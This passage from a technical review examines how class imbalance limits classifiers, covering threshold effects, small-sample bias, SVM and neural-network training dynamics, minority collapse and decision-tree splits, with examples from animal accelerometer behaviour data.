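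The shape of the curves matters too. They repeated the calculation with the double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve, so extreme values are more common. With a separation that gave a 20% error rate in the balanced case, the best classifier did no better than the trivial rule once the imbalance reached about 8 to 1. Beyond the running mean, both curves fall at the same rate, so the evidence for running stops growing. This limits even strong signals. With s = 4, the best rule never predicts running once there are more than exp(4√2) ≈ 286 other windows for each running window, whereas with bell curves it would still find 61% of running windows at 999 to 1. The resting class could have such a fat tail if a resting animal sometimes shakes itself violently.

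Imbalance does no damage if a large part of each class lies in a region where the other class never occurs. In an informal test, Drummond and Holte ran a decision tree on ten standard datasets. On a chess endgame dataset, nearly every leaf contained only one class, and the error rate stayed very low even under extreme imbalance. Six of the other datasets produced very few such leaves.

Ordinary algorithms can fall well short of the best classifier. One such algorithm, nearest neighbour, gives each window the label of the most similar training window. Even with unlimited training data, its reduction in the strongest case fell from 80% to 50% at an imbalance of 10 to 1, and to 10% at 50 to 1. A better algorithm would help, but only up to the limit set by the overlap.

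The argument also assumes that every miss of a class is equally serious, and that misses are not serious enough to offset the class's rarity. Drummond and Holte's *Learning to Live With False Alarms* concludes that when events have serious consequences, users must put up with many false alarms, as with the halfway boundary above. It also suggests redefining the class. Someone who wants to prevent train accidents could predict which car will have a wheel failure instead of which wheel will fail. Each car has eight wheels, so failures are less rare per car than per wheel. Similarly, a biologist could ask whether an animal ran at any time in an hour, if that is enough for the purpose.

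### A proposed threshold for collapse

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, try to predict how much imbalance a classifier can take before it stops finding the rare class. They use three quantities:

- η, the imbalance ratio, which is (1 − π)/π
- Δ, the separation between the classes, which is s
- κ, the number of training examples divided by the number of features

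Their recall formula is the one derived above, with Δ√κ in place of s:

recall = Φ(Δ√κ/2 − ln(η) / (Δ√κ)).

The paper then defines four regimes. The first three depend on how steeply the overall error changes with ln(η). The regime is normal when this slope is at most 10% of its steepest value, mild when it is up to 50%, and extreme above that. The fourth regime, catastrophic, begins at η = exp(Δ²κ/2). The abstract also claims that recall of the rare class collapses once ln(η) exceeds Δ√κ.

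This last condition doesn't follow from their formula. If Δ√κ = 4, the condition puts the collapse at an imbalance of about 55 to 1, where the formula still gives a recall of 0.84. The catastrophic regime would begin only at about 2,980 to 1. Recall is still 0.5 there, although they say that beyond this point the classifier labels everything as the common class. They treat the rare class's mean as its most extreme value, but half of the class lies beyond it. Their table gives average recalls of 0.24 to 0.34 within the catastrophic regime.

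The best classifier's overall error shrinks as imbalance grows, because the classifier could always predict the common class and be wrong only on the rare one. With s = 4, it falls from 2.3% for balanced classes to 0.28% at 99 to 1. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also make a mistake about the milder regimes, where they state that this error grows. The pattern they describe, with a slope that starts at zero, peaks and returns to zero, would fit the plain average of the two classes' error rates, which does grow.

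The factor √κ is the most serious weakness. They take it from earlier work without deriving it, and it implies that enough training data can push the classes further apart than they really are. For Δ = 1.5 and κ = 2, their table gives an average error of 14% near balance, but even perfect knowledge of the two classes could not bring it below 23%. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out the error of linear discriminant analysis when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. After correcting a bias that unequal class sizes cause, the effective separation is

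Δ² √(1 − p/n) / √(Δ² + p/n₁ + p/n₀),

where p is the number of features, n₁ and n₀ are the class counts, and n is their sum. This is always less than Δ and approaches Δ as the data grow. With Δ = 2, two equal classes and 100 examples per feature, it gives 1.98, while Δ√κ gives 20.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested their theory on an unnamed, balanced genomic dataset, discarding examples of one class to create imbalances of up to 100 to 1. Recall in the four methods with the most rigid assumptions, including linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, fell from about 0.75–0.80 to near zero by 20 to 1. Random forests declined more slowly and still found some cases at 100 to 1. These results agree with the theory that recall falls as imbalance grows, but they don't confirm the proposed thresholds. The paper reports no values of Δ or κ for the dataset, so the predicted threshold can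 only be estimated roughly from the recall at balance, which the formula sets at Φ(Δ√κ/2). A recall of 0.75–0.80 implies a catastrophic threshold between about 2.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. They saw the collapse at much higher imbalances, between 20 to 1 and 50 to 1, yet call this consistent with the theory.

They also report that precision rose with imbalance for most methods. By their formulas, precision should fall if the test data have the same imbalance as the training data. With s = 2, for example, it drops from 0.84 for balanced classes to 0.67 at 99 to 1. A rise would make sense if the test set stayed balanced, because a stricter boundary removes false positives faster than true positives.

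Discarding examples of one class lowered both its prevalence and its count. In the confusion matrices shown for 400 training examples, the rare class would have had no more than about four examples at 100 to 1. Logistic regression found none of the rare cases there, but it might have learned a poor boundary from so few examples, even if the best boundary would have found many of those cases.

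## How few examples spoil the learned boundary

The calculations so far used the exact position of each class. A real classifier must estimate these positions from training windows, and a rare class has few of them. The harm this does depends on the class count m, the number of features and the signal strength s.

### With one feature

Suppose movement intensity is the only feature. The average of m independent running windows typically differs from the true running mean by 1/√m standard deviations, which is 0.1 for 100 windows and 0.32 for ten. If everything else is known, this error has little effect when the signal is strong. At 1% prevalence and s = 4, estimating the running mean from ten windows typically moves the boundary by 0.07 standard deviations, so recall is between about 0.78 and 0.82 instead of 0.80. With s = 2, the boundary moves by 0.21, and recall is between 0.07 and 0.14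 instead of 0.10.

Having few examples also causes a small systematic error against the rare class, which King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe for wars and other rare political events. The best boundary contains the term ln((1 − π)/π)/s. Underestimating s raises 1/s by more than an equal overestimate lowers it: if the true s is 2, estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 give 0.67 and 0.40, which average 0.53 instead of 0.50. On average, the boundary therefore ends up too far towards the rare class. The tails of the two classes also illustrate this. The lowest of five running windows lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the running mean, and the lowest of 100 lies 2.5 below it, so five windows don't show how far down running can reach.

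Logistic regression models the logarithm of a class's odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. For one feature with a known weight, King and Zeng calculate that the estimated constant is off by about

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π)),

where n is the number of training examples. For a rare class this is close to −1/(2m). Ten examples make the estimated odds about 5% too low, and 100 make them 0.5% too low.

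King and Zeng also compared ordinary logistic regression with a corrected version on simulated data, this time estimating the weight too. Here are the largest differences in predicted probability, sorted by the number of events:

| Events (m) | Share of events | Sample size | Largest difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 500 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.1% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 14 | 2.8% | 500 | 3 |
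| 22 | 1.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 28 | 2.8% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.15% | 20,000 | 1.8 |
| 56 | 2.8% | 2,000 | 1 |

The difference depends on the number of rare events and hardly at all on their share of the sample. King and Zeng conclude that no sample is large enough to avoid the problem if the events are sufficiently rare, but their sample of 20,000 had a problem because it contained only 30 events. For that sample they also report a difference of 53.5% in relative risk, the ratio between the probabilities at a high and a low value of the feature. The 53.5 appears to be in percentage points, and the true ratio was about 7.4, or 740%, so the two methods differed by only about 7% of the ratio.

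More examples of the common class can't make up for having few rare ones. The estimated distance between the two class means has a typical error of √(1/m + 1/m₀), where m and m₀ are the numbers of rare and common examples. With 100 running windows, this error is 0.141 if there are 100 other windows, 0.110 if there are 500 and 0.1005 if there are 9,900. King and Zeng therefore advise against collecting more than roughly two to five times as many non-events as events, unless collecting non-events costs nothing.

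### With many features

A classifier with d features has to estimate d averages per class, and the errors add up. If the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared errors in a running mean estimated from m windows sum to about d/m. With 1,000 features and ten running windows, the estimated mean lies about √100 = 10 standard deviations from the true mean. This error is larger than the distance between the classes, even for a strong signal of s = 6.

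The consequences are easiest to follow in a nearest-mean classifier, which gives each window the label of the class whose average training window is closest. Suppose that there are enough windows of other behaviour to pin down their mean almost exactly. The squared distances of a running window are then approximately:

| Running window | To the estimated running mean | To the mean of other behaviour |
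|---|---|---|
| In the training set | d − d/m = 900 | d + s² = 1,036 |
| New | d + d/m = 1,100 | d + s² = 1,036 |

The classifier labels its training windows correctly because each one pulled the estimated mean towards itself, but it mislabels most new running windows. This gap is called overfitting. A typical new running window is closer to the right mean only if d/m is smaller than s², so the classifier needs more than d/s² = 28 running windows in its training data to find at least half of the running.

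Part of the damage is easy to undo. The line between the two estimated means still points roughly from other behaviour towards running, and along that line new windows of the two classes lie

s² / √(s² + d/m)

standard deviations apart. This is the formula of Wang and Jiang from the previous section, without the cost of estimating how the features vary together. Moving the boundary to the midpoint between the new windows of each class recovers much of the lost recall:

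| Running windows (m) | s = 2: nearest mean | s = 2: shifted | s = 4: nearest mean | s = 4: shifted | s = 6: nearest mean | s = 6: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

These are recalls for 1,000 features. For the shifted boundary, the false positive rate is 1 minus the recall, so a recall of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 30 running windows and s = 6, the classifier misses almost half of the running only because the boundary is in the wrong place. With s = 2, the boundary's direction is mostly noise, which shifting the boundary cannot fix.

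### How a support vector machine overfits the rare class

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse the same problem for support vector machines in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They put the mean of the rare class at μ and the mean of the common class at −μ, so the distance between them is s = 2‖μ‖. Each class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

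Given enough features for the number of examples, some flat boundary separates the training set perfectly, even though the two clouds overlap. The support vector machine picks the boundary with the widest margin κ. An example's score is its distance from that boundary, counted as positive on the rare side. Lyu and colleagues prove what happens to the scores as the numbers of examples and features grow together:

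- New examples of the rare class have scores that follow a bell curve around ρ‖μ‖ + β₀, and those of the common class follow one around −ρ‖μ‖ + β₀. Here ρ measures how well the learned direction agrees with the true one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The offset β₀ is negative, which puts the rare class closer to the boundary.
- Training examples follow the same bell curves, except that those which would have fallen short of the margin sit exactly on it. For the rare class, the training score is max(κ, the score a similar new example would get).

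Training moves the few training examples up to the margin by fitting the noise in each one, just as each window shifted the nearest mean towards itself. The classifier has not been fitted to the noise in new examples, so some of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

The number of features, d, limits the push. Averaged over all n training examples, the squared push cannot exceed (1 − ρ²)d/n, which Lyu and colleagues call an "overfitting budget" that both classes share. Their equations also imply that the total push is the same for both classes when the margin is widest. If the totals differed, moving the boundary towards the class with the smaller total would allow a wider margin within the same budget. A class with fewer examples therefore gets a larger push per example, which makes its training scores more misleading.

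They illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, ‖μ‖ = 1.75 (so s = 3.5) and a prevalence of 15%. The average push is 8,500/1,500 ≈ 5.7 times as large for a rare example as for a common one. More than half of the rare class's bell curve lies below the margin. Solving their equations for these settings gives the following results:

| Boundary and data | Rare examples found | Common examples wrongly called rare |
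|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, training examples | 100% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, new examples | 75% | 3% |
| Same direction, offset removed, new examples | 90% | 10% |
| Fewest errors, with both classes known exactly | 90% | 1.2% |

Even with perfect knowledge, the classifier would miss a tenth of the rare class because of the threshold effect from the previous section. Learning the boundary from few examples raises the share missed to a quarter and more than doubles the false positives. Shifting the boundary restores recall, but the false positive rate rises to 10% because the learned direction is imperfect (ρ ≈ 0.72).

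Even after the best shift, the error rate rises as the class gets rarer. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of examples per feature, so the rare class has fewer examples as its share falls. The scores also become less reliable as probabilities. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 500 features, the predicted probabilities of the rare class were more inflated the rarer the class was, even after the best shift.

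Real data show the same truncation. Lyu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three imbalanced datasets, using a pretrained neural network to compute the features for the images and texts:

| Data | Rare class | Features | Training examples | Rare examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in blood cells | Memory T cells | 2,000 | 953 | 191 |
| Photographs | Deer, against dogs | 512 | 555 | 56 |
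| Film reviews | Negative reviews | 768 | 6,377 | 128 |

In all three, the training scores looked like bell curves cut off at the margin, the test scores looked like complete bell curves, and the rare class was affected more. These results are evidence that the proposed mechanism also operates outside artificial data, but they don't test how many examples a class needs, because the true signal strength is unknown.

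The result also matters for logistic regression, which gradually approaches the same widest-margin boundary when it is trained in small steps on data that a flat boundary can separate. When there are too many examples per feature for perfect separation, the overfitting is milder and decreases as examples are added.

### How many examples are enough

Lyu and colleagues also study severe imbalance, where the common class has far more examples than there are features. They let the number of features d grow and tie everything else to powers of it:

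π ∝ d^(−a), ‖μ‖² ∝ d^b, n ∝ d^(1+c).

The outcome depends on whether a − c is below b, between b and 2b, or above 2b. These conditions are easier to interpret as counts. The rare class has m = πn examples, so m ∝ d^(1−(a−c)). If a − c is less than b, then m grows faster than d^(1−b), which is proportional to d/‖μ‖². If a − c is less than 2b, then m grows faster than d^(1−2b), which is proportional to d/‖μ‖⁴. This gives three regimes:

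| Rare examples (m) | Ordinary support vector machine | With a suitably shifted boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Well above d/‖μ‖² | Both error rates approach 0 | Both error rates approach 0 |
| Well between d/‖μ‖⁴ and d/‖μ‖² | Misses nearly the whole rare class | Both error rates approach 0 |
| Well below d/‖μ‖⁴ | No better than chance | No better than chance |

"Chance" here means that the average of the two classes' error rates is at least one half in the limit. Lyu and colleagues shift the boundary by requiring the margin on the rare side to be τ times as wide as on the common side, which leaves the direction unchanged. In the middle regime, τ has to be well above d/(m‖μ‖²) and well below √(d/m).

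The nearest-mean classifier explains both limits in the theorem, up to constant factors. Its boundary is in the wrong place when m is below d/s², which equals d/(4‖μ‖²). Its direction is useful only when s²/√(s² + d/m) is large, which for a strong signal requires m to be well above d/s⁴.

A stronger signal therefore greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Doubling s divides the first limit by 4 and the second by 16. Here are the limits for 1,000 features:

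| Signal strength (s) | ‖μ‖ | d/‖μ‖² | d/‖μ‖⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 250 | 63 |
| 6 | 3 | 111 | 12 |

For s = 6, thirty running windows fall between the two limits, and the shifted nearest-mean classifier did find 98% of running. For s = 4, thirty windows are below both limits, yet the shifted classifier still found 87%. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without bound. At realistic sizes, performance declines gradually, so the limits give only an order of magnitude. Lyu and colleagues saw all three regimes in simulations with 2,000 features and ‖μ‖ ≈ 2.7, for which the limits are about 270 and 37.

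Prevalence does not appear in either limit. In this theory, 100 examples of the rare class are as useful in a dataset of 10,000 as in one of 100,000. The threshold effect remains, but it depends on the logarithm of prevalence, which becomes negligible next to a signal that grows as a power of d. The effect can still matter with finite data.

Low error rates in both classes do not guarantee a high F1 either. With s = 6 and 30 running windows, the shifted nearest-mean classifier has a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. At 1% prevalence, this gives an F1 of only 0.56.

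The brown bear classifier used 36 features, and its results for running suggested s ≈ 5.8. These values give limits of about 4 and 0.5 windows, so the 148 running windows were far more than enough, even if they came from only 74 independent bouts. With the same 36 features, a behaviour with s = 1.9, the upper estimate for walking in the wild boar, would need well over 40 independent examples. These comparisons are rough because the bear classifier was a random forest, which doesn't draw one flat boundary, and because leakage probably inflated the estimate of s.

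The theorem applies to a linear classifier separating two classes whose features vary independently. The features need not follow a bell curve exactly, as long as extreme values are about as rare as in one. Accelerometer features are usually correlated, so 36 of them may contain far fewer than 36 independent sources of noise. Lyu and colleagues offer only conjectures for correlated features and for more than two classes.

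### When the common classes add noise

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, reach the same lower limit using a model that allows many classes, each with its own signal strength, and far more features than training examples in total. With well-chosen margins for each class, the error depends on m‖μ‖⁴/d for each of the two classes compared, where ‖μ‖ is now the length of a class's own mean vector in standard deviations. For the error to be low, this number has to be well above 1, so m has to be well above d/‖μ‖⁴.

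Lyu and colleagues assume so many common examples that the noise in them averages out, but in Mor and Carmon's model even the common class has fewer examples than there are features, so its noise doesn't average out. Ordinary training adds up the examples of each class, then subtracts from each sum the average of the sums over all classes. The largest class contributes the most noise to this average, and that noise can swamp the few examples of the rare class.

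Suppose that m‖μ‖⁴/d is 9 for the rare class and that a second class has an equally strong signal. If the classifier has no offset, the probability that the second class outscores the rare one on a rare example is:

| Size of the second class | Ordinary training | Best margins for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rare class | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 times as large | 18% | 0.2% |
| 100 times as large | 38% | 0.1% |

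The rare class has the same examples and the same signal in every row. Adding examples of the common class makes the rare class harder to recognise under ordinary training, but easier with suitable margins. If ordinary training also learns an offset and the class sizes differ at all, almost all of at least one class is misclassified in the limit.

Simulations with 100,000 features closely matched Mor and Carmon's formulas, including their predictions for macro F1. Many predictions also held for a classifier with curved boundaries on ten kinds of images, with 5 to 500 training examples per class. When Mor and Carmon retrained a whole neural network on such images, the results only partly matched the formulas. One correction that the formulas predicted would do badly worked about as well as the margin method. The formulas treat the features as fixed, but a network can change them as it learns.

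Which model applies depends on how many windows there are relative to features. The bear data has 12,731 windows of other behaviour and 36 features, which is closer to the setting of Lyu and colleagues' theorem. A few hundred windows with thousands of features would be closer to Mor and Carmon's.

*Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in between, where the number of examples in each class grows in proportion to the number of features. In this model, imbalance mainly shifts the offset of a support vector machine, so balanced accuracy drops while the area under the ROC curve hardly changes. The paper's formulas accurately predicted the balanced accuracy of linear classifiers on images of digits, clothes and faces. A badly placed boundary would go unnoticed in a study that reports only the ROC area.

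The harm also depends on how wide a margin the training procedure requires. In the model of Loffredo and colleagues, requiring a wide margin gives the best accuracy for balanced classes, but the classifier soon becomes little better than random as the training set becomes less balanced. A narrower margin lowers the peak accuracy but tolerates more imbalance.

### When the rare class is the tail of a common one

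All of these models give the rare class its own cloud, which can lie near the others or far away. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, instead consider a single cloud where every point beyond a flat boundary belongs to the rare class. A behaviour such as "fast running" could fit this model if it is defined as running above a certain intensity. Raising that threshold makes the class rarer but doesn't create a gap between it and slower running.

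Rare examples are unusually informative in this case because they lie close to the boundary the classifier has to learn. If the class is the top half of a bell curve, its members lie on average 0.80 standard deviations beyond the cutoff. That average falls to 0.34 for the top 1% and 0.28 for the top 0.1%. Common examples mostly lie far from the boundary, so they do little to help locate it.

Training on very few rare examples can produce a poor classifier. Many directions then give a low training error as long as the offset makes the classifier label almost everything as common, so training tends to match the class shares but learn the wrong direction. With more balanced training data, labelling almost everything as common gives a higher training error. But Pezzicoli and colleagues find that the best share of rare examples in training is generally not 50% and depends on the amount of data,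 the randomness in the training procedure and how rare the class is in the population.

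## What training does to rare classes in neural networks and in decision trees

Neural networks and decision trees both learn by improving an average over all training windows. A rare class contributes little to that average, so both can learn it poorly, though in different ways.

### A rare class's share of the gradient

With the windows grouped by class, a network's cross-entropy loss (the average of −log of the true class's probability) is

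L = Σ_k π_k L_k,

where L_k is the average loss on class k. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its filters and scores. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and it splits up in the same way:

∇L = Σ_k π_k ∇L_k.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. For one window, the slope of the loss with respect to the score z_k is p_k − 1 if k is the true class and p_k if it is not. An untrained network with two classes gives each a probability of about 0.5, so every window pushes the weights about equally hard. A class with 1% of the windows then supplies about 1% of the total push.

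The quickest way to lower the loss is to change the offset of the running score, which raises or lowers it for all windows alike. Here are the pushes on that offset when running makes up 1% of the data:

| Predicted probability of running | Upward push from running windows | Downward push from other windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (untrained) | 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 |
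| 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

The pushes balance once the network gives every window a 1% probability of running. Running windows then supply half of the total push, so their share is 1% only early in training. By this point the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06, but the loss on running windows has risen from 0.69 to 4.6. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) shows that networks tend to learn such a constant prediction first, and gives an exact solution for linear networks.

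### Why recall of the rare class can fall before it rises

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a network on two classes, one with 60 times as many examples as the other. Within the first pass through the training data, recall rose to 1 for the common class and fell to 0 for the rare one. They call this the "minority initial drop".

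They also derive when it happens. Let C be the length of the common class's contribution to the gradient divided by the length of the rare class's, and let α be the angle between the two. A small step lowers the rare class's loss only if

1 + C cos(α) > 0.

If the angle between the two classes' gradients is greater than 90°, each class's part of the step raises the other class's loss, and the common class's part is C times as long. With C = 1, both losses fall at any angle below 180°. With C = 60, both fall only if the angle is below 91°. As the network fits the common class, that class's gradient shrinks and the rare class's loss can start to fall. Francazi and colleagues expect the delay before this happens to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio.

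To test this explanation, they rescaled the two contributions to the same length at every step. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the network was better than the ordinary network was at any point in 3,500 epochs.

Rescaling was not enough with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used to train most networks, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A batch contains few rare examples, so the direction of their average gradient is noisy. A batch of 128 windows from the brown bear data would contain 1.5 running windows on average, and 23% of such batches would contain none. The drop disappeared again when every batch held the same number of examples from each class.

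Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, looked for the same pattern in 30 two-class datasets. In most of them, training recall of the rare class fell to 0 early on, while recall of the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs. The exceptions are informative:

- One dataset had an imbalance of 110 to 1 but very well separated classes. Its silhouette coefficient, a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.91. The network learned both classes at the same rate and also recognised new examples of both.
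- Another dataset had an imbalance of 111 to 1 and less separation, but more than 1,290 rare examples. The network learned the rare class more slowly, but without the early drop.
- A dataset with only seven rare examples did show the drop, although its imbalance was much lower, at 36 to 1.

The last two results fit the explanation about noisy batches. Mustapha and colleagues set the batch size to between 1/100 and 1/32 of the dataset, so a typical batch from the second dataset had about ten or more rare examples, and at most about one in five batches from the third dataset had any.

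Francazi and colleagues point out that the ratio of the gradients, not the imbalance itself, causes the drop. A class that is hard to learn can affect the other classes in the same way as a common class.

### Why Adam can learn rare classes faster than gradient descent

Even without an initial drop, a network can learn a rare class slowly. Suppose each class has its own weight, which starts at a distance of 1 from its best value, and the loss on the class is half the squared distance. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies the distance by 1 − π_k at every step, where π_k is the class's share of the data. After 100 steps, the distance is almost zero for a class with half the data, but still 0.37 for a class with 1% and 0.90 for one with 0.1%. Much larger steps would make the common class's weight overshoot its best value.

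Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Both contain the factor π_k, which cancels, so all the classes in this example approach their best values at the same speed.

The example comes from *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), by Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues. They also prove a result for a simple classifier in which all examples of a class are identical and the classes share no features. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the loss on class k after time t is proportional to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the fraction of examples in class k. A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the loss falls exponentially at a rate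 that does not depend on π_k.

In the first experiment, with a small language model, SGD made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on common and rare words alike. A second experiment used pictures of handwritten digits to test whether imbalance was the cause. The ten original classes had about 5,000 examples each. About 10,000 new classes, with five examples each, were made by putting a barcode in the corner of existing pictures, so that rare classes made up half the data. Every training step used the whole training set, which ruled out noisy batches as the cause. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves.

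A neural network learns common classes faster because their examples resemble each other, so the weight updates from those examples add up. When Kunstner and colleagues made all the examples nearly unrelated to each other, gradient descent fitted every class quickly despite the imbalance.

Later work weakens the claim that imbalance makes gradient descent fall behind Adam. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, repeated one of the imbalanced image experiments with a more modern network and a limit on the size of the gradient. The difference in final training loss shrank from 0.183 to 0.012, and SGD was ahead for most of the training. Adam beat SGD by about 11% on human DNA, even though the symbols to predict are almost equally common. In most of their set-ups, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones.

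Studies of language models suggest the same. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD with small batches had no particular difficulty with rare words. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), limiting the gradients allowed SGD to take larger steps, which reduced its disadvantage against Adam from more than 50% to about 2.3% in a model with 7 billion weights. But *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) again found that SGD did poorly on rare classes, while Adam did better and Muon, a newer method, did best. Gradient descent can therefore be slow to learn rare classes, but how slow depends on the batch size, the step size and the network.

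These studies mostly measure how fast the training loss falls, not how well the network recognises new examples. Mustapha and colleagues used Adam throughout and still saw the early drop, so Adam doesn't prevent it. This is probably because Adam rescales each weight separately, not each class. With only two classes, both affect the same weights, and the common class dominates the gradient of each weight.

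### Minority collapse

A network can also lose the ability to tell several rare classes apart. Its last layer computes the score of class k as z_k = w_k · h, where h lists the features the earlier layers extracted from the window and w_k is the direction in feature space that counts as evidence for class k. If two classes have the same w_k, they get the same score for every window.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted that the last-layer weights of all the rare classes point in the same direction when the imbalance is large enough. They call this minority collapse. Their model keeps only the last layer and assumes that the earlier layers can produce any features for any training example, as long as the features and the last-layer weights don't become too large on average. Each common class has n_A examples and each rare class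 has n_B. When the classes are balanced, the best directions are spread as far apart as possible. As n_A/n_B grows, spreading out the common classes lowers the loss more, and the directions of the rare classes move closer together. Beyond a finite ratio, they are identical.

They then found the collapse in real networks trained on ten classes of images. With seven common classes, one network collapsed at a ratio of 3,000 on pictures of clothing, with two examples of each rare class, and at 5,000 on photographs, with one. Accuracy on the rare classes can fall before a network collapses. In another experiment, the researchers kept five or six training examples of each rare class and increased only the number of common examples. At a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes was lower than with balanced data. For clothing it ranged from 6% to 34%, where guessing would give 10%.

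There is no universal critical ratio, because the collapse depends on how strongly training penalises large weights and features. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out the exact threshold for a similar model. The rare classes collapse when

λ > √n_B / N,

where N is the total number of examples and λ = √(λ_W λ_H) combines the penalties on the weights and on the features. With five classes of 500 examples and five of 100, the threshold is 10/3,000 = 0.0033, and a real network collapsed at that value. With λ = 0.005, a ratio of only 3 to 1 was enough.

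The formula seems to depend on the class count, but that comes from adding up the feature penalty over all examples. Averaging it instead, so that λ_H = a/N for some constant a, turns the condition into

n_B / N < a λ_W.

A rare class then merges with the others when its prevalence falls below the product of the two penalties. Recording for longer would help only if the penalties also became weaker.

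Later papers extend the result to other kinds of networks. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives exact thresholds for features that cannot be negative, as in many real networks. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes also collapse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to examples of the same class. According to the summary in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), class sizes affect the spacing of the classes even without a full collapse.

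These models don't account for signal strength, because they allow any example to have any features. They also apply only when there are at least two rare classes. The bear data had only one, running, but a network might have merged playing, fighting, shaking and scratching if the team had kept them.

### Fitting every training window and missing new ones

After collapse, the network makes errors even on the training set because it can't separate the rare classes. With weaker penalties, a large network usually fits the training set but misses many new examples of the rare class. In Mustapha and colleagues' experiments, training recall eventually reached 100% for both classes, but recall of the rare class on new examples was generally much lower. The network had fitted the noise in the few rare examples, much as a support vector machine pushes rare examples up to the margin.

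Preventing a network from memorising individual examples can make it worse at learning rare classes. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained with a strong penalty on memorisation. The classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. The penalty may also have blocked other kinds of learning, so 80 images is not a general minimum for learning a class.

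Feldman proved that a classifier may have to memorise the labels of unusual examples to come close to the lowest possible error, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) explains. If the training data contain only one bout of a bear running through deep snow, the network can recognise the next such bout only if it has learned that this odd signal means running. But if someone labelled the bout wrongly, the network will memorise the mistake, because it can't tell an unusual example from a mislabelled one.

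Adding data on other behaviours can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on a given class. The theory in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) predicts that accuracy on a class with many unusual examples may fall as the other classes grow. Mor and Carmon's model gave a similar result for ordinary training.

### What a tree gains by isolating a rare class

A decision tree has no gradient, but its choice of questions also depends on class size. A common measure of impurity is the Gini impurity, the probability that two windows drawn at random from a group have different labels:

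G = 1 − Σ_k p_k²,

where p_k is the share of class k in the group. For two classes this equals 2p(1 − p), the form in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016). The tree picks the split that lowers the weighted average of this impurity most.

All the bear windows together have an impurity of 0.601. Here is how much three possible first splits would lower it:

| First split | Drop in impurity |
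|---|---|
| Resting on one side, everything else on the other | 0.386 |
| Running on one side, everything else on the other | 0.016 |
| Two equal halves, with 63% resting in one and 42% in the other | 0.016 |

In the last row, the other behaviours stay in the same proportions to each other. At this point, a perfect test for running is worth no more than a very poor test for resting.

This does not necessarily matter if the tree keeps growing. Once it has split off resting and feeding, 148 of the remaining 1,996 windows are windows of running, and isolating them lowers the impurity of that group by 0.137. No other split could lower it more.

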